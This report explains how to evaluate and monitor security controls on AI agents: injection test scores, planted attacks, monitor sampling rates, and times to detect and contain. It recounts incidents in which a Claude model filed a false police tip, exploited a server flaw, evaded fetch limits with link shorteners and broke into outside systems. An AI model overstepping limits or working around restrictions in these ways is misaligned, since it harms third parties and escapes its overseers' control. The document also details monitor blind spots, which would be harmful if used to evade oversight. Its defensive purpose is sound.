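|---|---|---|
| Security of the model itself | 10 | Resisting attempts to extract its training data |
| Interaction | 14 | Resisting instructions hidden in webpages |
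| Operation | 9 | Stopping a task in an emergency |
| Basic security | 22 | Keeping logs for the required period |

Each metric is a pass rate, and a test case that times out counts as a failure. Using the same scale makes the metrics easy to combine, but it hides differences in severity, since a missing log and a stolen customer list each count as one failed test case. Because timeouts count as failures, a slow agent can also get the same pass rate as an insecure one.

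Suppose one agent passes every test on 54 of the 55 metrics but obeys every instruction hidden in a webpage or document, while another passes 98% of the tests on each metric. With equal weights, the first agent scores 98.2% and the second 98.0%. Averaging within the four groups first gives almost the same scores. But a planted document hijacks the first agent every time and the second only once in 50 attempts. The first agent's other strengths don't protect it, because the attacker chooses which weakness to exploit.

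The AI Risk Quadrant, a set of ratings by independent researchers, keeps more detail by scoring agents on three dimensions: attack surface, blast radius (how much damage a hijacked agent could do) and defence controls. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* describes the edition for the second quarter of 2026, which rated 100 agents. The 11% are agents that combine a large attack surface with strong defences. Another 40% are in a category called "Exposed Giants", which accounts for 60% of the total measured risk.

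Separate scores for three dimensions are better than one overall score, but the defence score still combines very different controls. Every computer-use agent in the ratings got zero for output guardrails, which include blocking routes for stealing data. Good scores for other controls could partly offset that zero in a total, so a buyer would need to see it separately. Good logging can raise a total in a similar way. Of the 100 agents, 37 scored well on logging and poorly on the four components that prevent or limit harm, so their operators could reconstruct a theft afterwards but would have few ways to stop it.

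Only 17% of the credits that the ratings give for defences are independently verified, which here means supported by public sources. A credit for a sandbox is therefore closer to an implementation measure than to a test of whether the sandbox works. Help Net Security reports that sandboxing cuts residual risk by a factor of about 2.6, but this seems to be a change in the rating, not a count of prevented attacks. A customer's configuration can also change a product's score by more than the gap between whole classes of agent. The researchers recommend scoring each product twice, as the vendor ships it and as the customer has set it up.

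Evaluators can keep an average from hiding a fatal weakness by requiring a minimum score on every metric before averaging, or by using the lowest metric as the overall score. Both methods need enough test cases. If an agent's true pass rate is 95% on all 55 metrics and each has 20 test cases, there is a 59% chance that at least one measured pass rate will be 80% or lower, in which case a minimum above 80% would reject a good agent by chance.

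A more informative single score would be based on the routes an attacker can take. The evaluator multiplies the shares of attacks that get past each stage of a route, because controls on the same route can compensate for each other. The agent's overall score is that of its weakest route, because a strong control on one route can't make up for a weak one on another. In the office assistant example, 1.2% of attacks result in a forged payment. Suppose that, in the same kind of test, 3% of attacks get a customer's phone number into a link in the answer, and no control screens links. The assistant's score is then 3%, which a link check would lower but better payment checks would not.

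## Monitoring the controls in operation

Those shares all come from tests in which the evaluator knows which emails are attacks. Nobody labels the emails that reach a deployed office assistant, so its operator can count the emails the controls block but not the attacks they miss.

Suppose the input filter normally flags 109 tool results a day, nine of which are injections. One week it flags only 102 a day, and the staff who review them find only two injections a day. Attackers may have sent only two malicious emails a day, or they may still have sent ten, with new wording that got eight past the filter. The block rate and precision would be the same in both cases, because the number of attacks caught is the number sent multiplied by the detection rate, and the operator sees only the product.

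### What an operator can count

Operators can read some signals straight from their logs, while others require people to review items or plant attacks:

| Signal | How the operator gets it |
|---|---|
| Items blocked per 1,000 screened | The control's log |
| Delay added by each control | Timestamps in the harness |
| Items passed unscreened because a control had failed | Timeouts and errors in the harness log |
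| Actions missing from the control's log | Comparison with the bank's or mail server's own records |
| Precision | People read the flagged items |
| Detection rate | The operator plants attacks |

Failures that leave a control off are easy to count, but the count can understate the risk. If the filter times out at random on 0.5% of tool results and the harness passes them anyway, the detection rate falls only from 90% to about 89.6%. But if very long attachments cause the timeouts, an attacker who adds one to an email may get past the filter every time. The harness could hold unscreened items until the filter recovers, but this would cause longer delays.

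To find actions missing from a control's log, the operator might compare the bank's list of payments with the payment decisions in the gateway's log every night. This tests coverage on live traffic, but only for routes that leave a record elsewhere.

A week of reading flagged results gives a fairly tight estimate of precision. With 63 injections among 763 flags, the 95% interval runs from about 6.5% to 10.4%.

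### Searching for missed attacks

The filter passes about 100,000 results a day, and one of them is an attack. If someone reviews n passed results at random, the chance of seeing at least one missed attack is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^n. That chance reaches 95% at about 300,000 reviews, which would take 2,500 hours at 30 seconds each, assuming the reviewer recognizes the attack. Estimating the miss rate to within about 50% would require finding around 15 missed attacks, or about 1.5 million reviews.

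A small audit that finds no attacks is weak evidence that the controls miss few of them. If reviewers check a random sample of 1,000 passed results and find no attacks, the 95% upper bound on the share of attacks among passed results is 0.3%. At 100,000 passed results a day, that would be up to 300 missed attacks a day.

Targeted review finds more attacks than random review for the same effort. Suppose the 1,000 highest-scoring results below the filter's threshold contain 60% of the missed attacks. Reading those 1,000 every day for five days would find about three attacks, compared with an expected 0.05 from 5,000 random reviews. The operator can also look for missed attacks by investigating actions that other controls blocked. For example, when a permission rule blocks a payment to an unknown account, the operator can check which emails the assistant had read in that session.

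Targeted review is biased because it finds only attacks that some control rates as suspicious. It misses any injection that the filter scores near zero and that leads to a permitted action, so the number found is a minimum. The operator can correct for this by also reviewing a random sample of the remaining results and weighting each attack found there by the inverse of the sampling rate. With 500 reviews from the other 98,891 results, each attack found counts as about 198. The estimate is right on average but nearly useless on any given day, since each attack found in the sample raises it by about 198.

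Another way to estimate the filter's detection rate is capture-recapture, which biologists use to estimate fish populations. The filter and the action check both log their verdicts without blocking anything, and people confirm the catches. If the two controls err independently, the share of the check's catches that the filter also caught estimates the filter's detection rate. If they tend to miss the same attacks, the method can undercount the attacks that got past both. In the earlier example of 1,000 attacks, each control caught 900 and both caught 854. The method would put the total at 900 × 900/854, or about 948. Since at least one control caught 946 attacks, this implies that two or three got past both, when the true number was 54.

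Companies with a lot of traffic use language models as reviewers, but often still review only a sample. The blog ai.rud.is (2026) lists the sampling rates in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report for two monitors that read internal traffic after it occurs. The last column is calculated from those rates, assuming the monitor samples each event independently.

| Internal traffic | Share sampled | Repeats needed for a 95% chance of sampling one |
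|---|---|---|
| Extended-thinking output from common agent harnesses | 100% | 1 |
| Impactful tool calls from common coding harnesses | 25% | 11 |
| Extended-thinking output with signs of tool use | 5% | 59 |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | about 1,500 |
| All other traffic | 0.02% | about 15,000 |

It makes sense to focus most of the effort on high-impact calls. The low sampling rates are enough to spot a habit that a model repeats thousands of times, but a single harmful act in the category sampled at 0.2% will almost certainly go unread. Even a sampled event can be missed, because the monitor for the first and third categories reads only what the model wrote, not the prompt it was answering.

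### Planting attacks in live traffic

An operator doesn't have to search for attacks it planted itself. For the office assistant, someone on the security team sends ten emails a day from outside addresses, each asking for a payment to an account the company controls or for the details of an invented customer. If every control fails, the money stays with the company. The team keeps the list of planted emails where neither the filter nor the assistant can read it. After each test, the team deletes any notes the assistant saved, so that they don't affect its later work.

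If the filter catches 270 of 300 planted emails, its estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 86% to 93%. A person reading randomly selected emails full-time for a year couldn't estimate the rate that precisely. Planted attacks also test the reviewers, because the team will find out if a reviewer dismisses a planted email that the filter flagged.

The 90% applies only to the emails the security team planted. Real attackers may write differently, and the team will tend to plant attacks it already knows. The figure also drifts upward if the filter's developers add missed test emails to the training data, since the filter then improves on the test without necessarily improving on other attacks. New attacks from outside testers help with both problems. The team should also leave planted emails out of its counts of real attacks. With ten real and ten planted injections a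 day, a chart that included both would show twice the true number.

The two methods complement each other. Planted attacks give a detection rate for known kinds of attack, and targeted review sometimes finds a new kind, which the team can then include in later planted attacks.

### Time to detect, contain and patch

When an attack does get through, the damage often depends on how long it lasts. Three measures are useful here:

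- Time to detect runs from the start of the incident until someone who can stop the agent knows about it.
- Time to contain runs from the start of the incident until the harm can no longer continue, so it normally includes the time to detect.
- Patch half-life is the time it takes for the number of vulnerable installations to fall by half after the disclosure of a flaw.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun define the last two, and ask for the median time to contain along with the slowest cases. The median alone can be misleading. Suppose the office assistant has 20 incidents in a year, and the operator contains 19 within five minutes and the other after 60 days. The median is at most five minutes no matter how long the last incident takes, but that incident probably caused nearly all the harm. With only 20 incidents, the operator may as well report the longest time, because estimating a 99th percentile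 would require hundreds.

Detection times leave out every incident that nobody has found. If a monitor stops catching slow, quiet attacks, those attacks drop out of the data and the median time to detect falls. A thorough search of old logs turns up incidents that are months old, which raises the median. An operator who rewards a team for a low median therefore discourages it from searching.

Patch half-life, the time it takes for half of the vulnerable customers to install a fix, similarly doesn't show how long the slowest customers take. Suppose 800 companies use the office assistant, and its maker fixes the rule that let it email anyone who had recently written in. If 400 companies are still vulnerable two days later, the half-life is two days. If the number kept halving every two days, 25 would be left after ten days. In practice, some customers will have switched off updates, and 100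 might still be vulnerable after two months. Attackers can look for those 100, so the half-life should be reported with the share still unpatched after 30 or 60 days. Installing the fix also doesn't undo earlier damage, such as a false bank account already saved in the assistant's memory.

Real incidents are too rare to measure containment well, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend fire drills, in which the operator causes a safe but detectable incident, such as an endless loop, and times the shutdown. In a drill for the office assistant, a test session might start sending 20 emails a minute to an internal address at two o'clock on a Sunday morning:

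| Event | Minutes after the first email |
|---|---|
| Automatic alert | 1 |
| The person on call responds | 38 |
| That person revokes the assistant's mail permission | 41 |
| The last queued email leaves | 47 |

The time to contain is 47 minutes, because emails kept going out after the permission was removed. Waiting for a person took 37 of those minutes. An automatic limit of 50 emails per session would have stopped the loop in under three minutes. Jobs that an agent has handed to the system's scheduler can also keep running after a shutdown, so some drills should include a scheduled job.

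The same drill can also show how much a slow response costs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun define cost-exploit susceptibility as the expected amount an attacker can make the agent spend over a fixed period. A loop that runs up €40 an hour in computing charges would cost about €31 in this drill and nearly €2,500 if nobody responded between Friday evening and Monday morning.

Drills make detection look better than it is because the staged incident is meant to be noticed. They are a fair test of everything after the alert, as long as the staff don't know when to expect a drill.

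### The false police tip

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 used a Philadelphia police website to submit a false tip about an unsolved murder. It was taking part in an automated test that had it make up and perform tasks on randomly chosen webpages. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the tip claimed that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page didn't describe a suspect. The police account in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* gives most of the dates:

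| Date | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| July 18 | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| September 28 | Anthropic finds it and ends the test | 72 |
| October 7 | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| October 9 | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

Claude's false tip to a Philadelphia crime website took 72 days to detect. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the incident until Anthropic told them. The police called the two-month delay in detection and reporting unacceptable. The harm was small because the website's records had the tip marked as spam and it never reached investigators, but the spam flag didn't shorten the delay.

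A monitor looking for injections would have found none, because nobody had attacked the agent. One that compared the agent's actions with its instructions might also have missed the tip, since the instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but not submitting forms. A daily list of every form the agent sent to an outside website would have been cruder but might well have worked better.

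Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the false tip with other sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted. In the other cases, Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to evade limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. In most of them, Claude couldn't finish a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. That pattern suggests targeting review at sessions where the agent fails several times and then tries a tool or address it hasn't used before, which should take little effort to detect.

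Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. Search Engine Journal reports that new detection measures blocked all the reported cases in Anthropic's tests. This is a useful regression test, but it covers only cases Anthropic had already found, so it doesn't establish a detection rate for undiscovered cases.

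### What wider searches found

An earlier set of incidents gives better evidence about missed cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

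Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on July 23 and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. An AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, the earliest from April. The review missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and identified a fourth incident, from January. This raised the longest known time to detect from about three months to about seven, although the monitoring hadn't changed.

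Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million (1.9%), and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding four out of four is encouraging but leaves the search's detection rate very uncertain. If the search caught only 47% of such incidents, it would still have had a 5% chance of catching all four. The four also came from tests built by the same partner and shared a cause, so they may have been easier to find than unfamiliar incidents. Less than three weeks after publishing this result, Anthropic discovered the police tip. This doesn't contradict the result, since Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe, but a clean search is informative only about the kind of incident it was designed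 to find.

These delays are also a poor guide to how fast Anthropic would notice an attack on a customer's agent, because the hacking tests ran without the classifiers and monitoring that accompany its released models. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic has since added a classifier for test environments that blocks an attempted escape before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The time to contain is close to zero for attempts the classifier flags, so any long delays in future will come from attempts it misses.

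There is good evidence that large log searches can find serious incidents, and that a first search can miss some. There is much less evidence on how often routine monitoring catches an attack in progress, and companies can report only the incidents they know about.

### Alarms for drift

A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, plots a measure over time with limits based on its normal variation. The usual limits are three standard deviations above and below the average. If the filter flags 109 results on an average day and the count varies only by chance, the standard deviation is √109, or about 10.4. The operator would investigate any day with fewer than 78 flags or more than 140. Chance alone would cause a false alarm about once a year.

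This chart would quickly reveal a filter that had crashed or started flagging every invoice, but it would rarely signal that the filter had stopped detecting injections altogether. In that case, the average number of flags would fall only from 109 to 100, because 100 of the flags were already false positives, and the chance of an alarm would be about 1% a day.

Planted attacks make a better chart. With 70 a week and a detection rate of 90%, the filter should miss about seven. Suppose the operator raises an alarm whenever it misses 13 or more:

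| True detection rate | Chance of an alarm in a given week |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2% |
| 80% | 66% |
| 70% | 99% |

That gives about one false alarm a year and a good chance of noticing a serious decline within a week or two. Detecting slower declines requires a longer window. The figures depend on the planted emails being independent, and 70 copies of one email with different names would not be independent.

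Live counts usually vary more than chance alone would predict. For example, suppliers send more invoices at the end of the month, and few people write on Sundays. The operator can set the limits from several months of the assistant's history and compare each day with the same day of the week.

Drift tests compare the distribution of a property, such as the length of tool results or the filter's scores, with its distribution in an earlier period. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common choice, measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. With 100,000 results in each period, a gap of 0.6 percentage points is statistically significant, so the test would raise an alarm nearly every day over changes that don't matter. A fixed limit on the size of the gap, such as five percentage points, is more practical.

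A test for shifts in the distribution of detector scores would catch the arrival of a new library of contracts that makes a threshold set on emails useless. It wouldn't catch attackers, because ten injections among 100,000 results can shift the distribution by at most 0.01 percentage points, far below any sensible alert limit.

Some changes should trigger a retest without waiting for an alarm:

| Change | What to test again |
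|---|---|
| New model or model settings | Attacks on the whole agent, and the threshold of any detector that reads the model's activations |
| New tool | Coverage of the tool's actions, and the filter's false-alarm rate on its results |
| New policy | Last week's logged calls, run through the old and new policies, with a person reading every decision that differs |

The operator may not hear about every change. A model's provider can alter a default setting or send some requests to an older model, as happened in the tests described earlier. Dehghantanha and Homayoun ask evaluators to record the agent's version, a digital fingerprint of its prompts and policies, and its list of tools. If the harness records the same details for every live session, along with the name of the model that answered, a program can trigger a retest as soon as one of them changes. Some providers' changes will still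 not appear in these records, which is another reason to keep planting attacks.

### Monitoring duties and a small dashboard

Official guidance calls for monitoring but leaves the choice of metrics to organizations. In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) describe the NIST and ISO security standards as based on five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. They argue that web systems built on language models need stronger, dedicated measures, and they list continuous monitoring after deployment among the unsolved problems. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework also calls for organizations to monitor AI systems in production and plan for incidents.

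Article 72 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to collect and analyze data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. An assistant that screens job applicants would fall within that class, but one that sorts supplier mail probably would not. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, so a provider should check the date that now applies to its kind of system.

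Without official limits, the office assistant's operator has to choose its own. A small dashboard could have one row for each stage and one for the shutdown:

| Stage | Measure | Source | Limit | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Planted injections missed in a week | 70 planted emails | 12 | Security team | Hold mail from new senders and retest the filter |
| Reasoning | Sessions without a verdict from the reasoning check | Harness log | 0.5% | Agent developers | Turn off payments in those sessions |
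| Tool use | Payments with no decision in the gateway's log | Bank records and gateway log | 0 | Accounts manager | Suspend payment rights |
| Output | Marker strings in outgoing mail or links | Mail and network logs | 0 | Privacy officer | Stop outgoing mail and trace the session |
| Shutdown | Longest time to contain in the last four drills | Drill records | 15 minutes | Operations manager | Fix the slowest step and repeat the drill |

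Only the first row estimates a detection rate. The reasoning row counts only missing verdicts, because measuring the quality of verdicts requires labeled sessions. A check that approved everything would therefore pass. The payments and marker rows have a limit of zero because a single event justifies stopping the assistant while someone investigates.

The owner needs the authority to carry out the response. If the accounts manager has to ask a director before suspending payments, the time to contain includes the wait for the director. In the earlier example, the slowest step of the drill was waking someone up, and the drill would exceed its 15-minute limit by 32 minutes.
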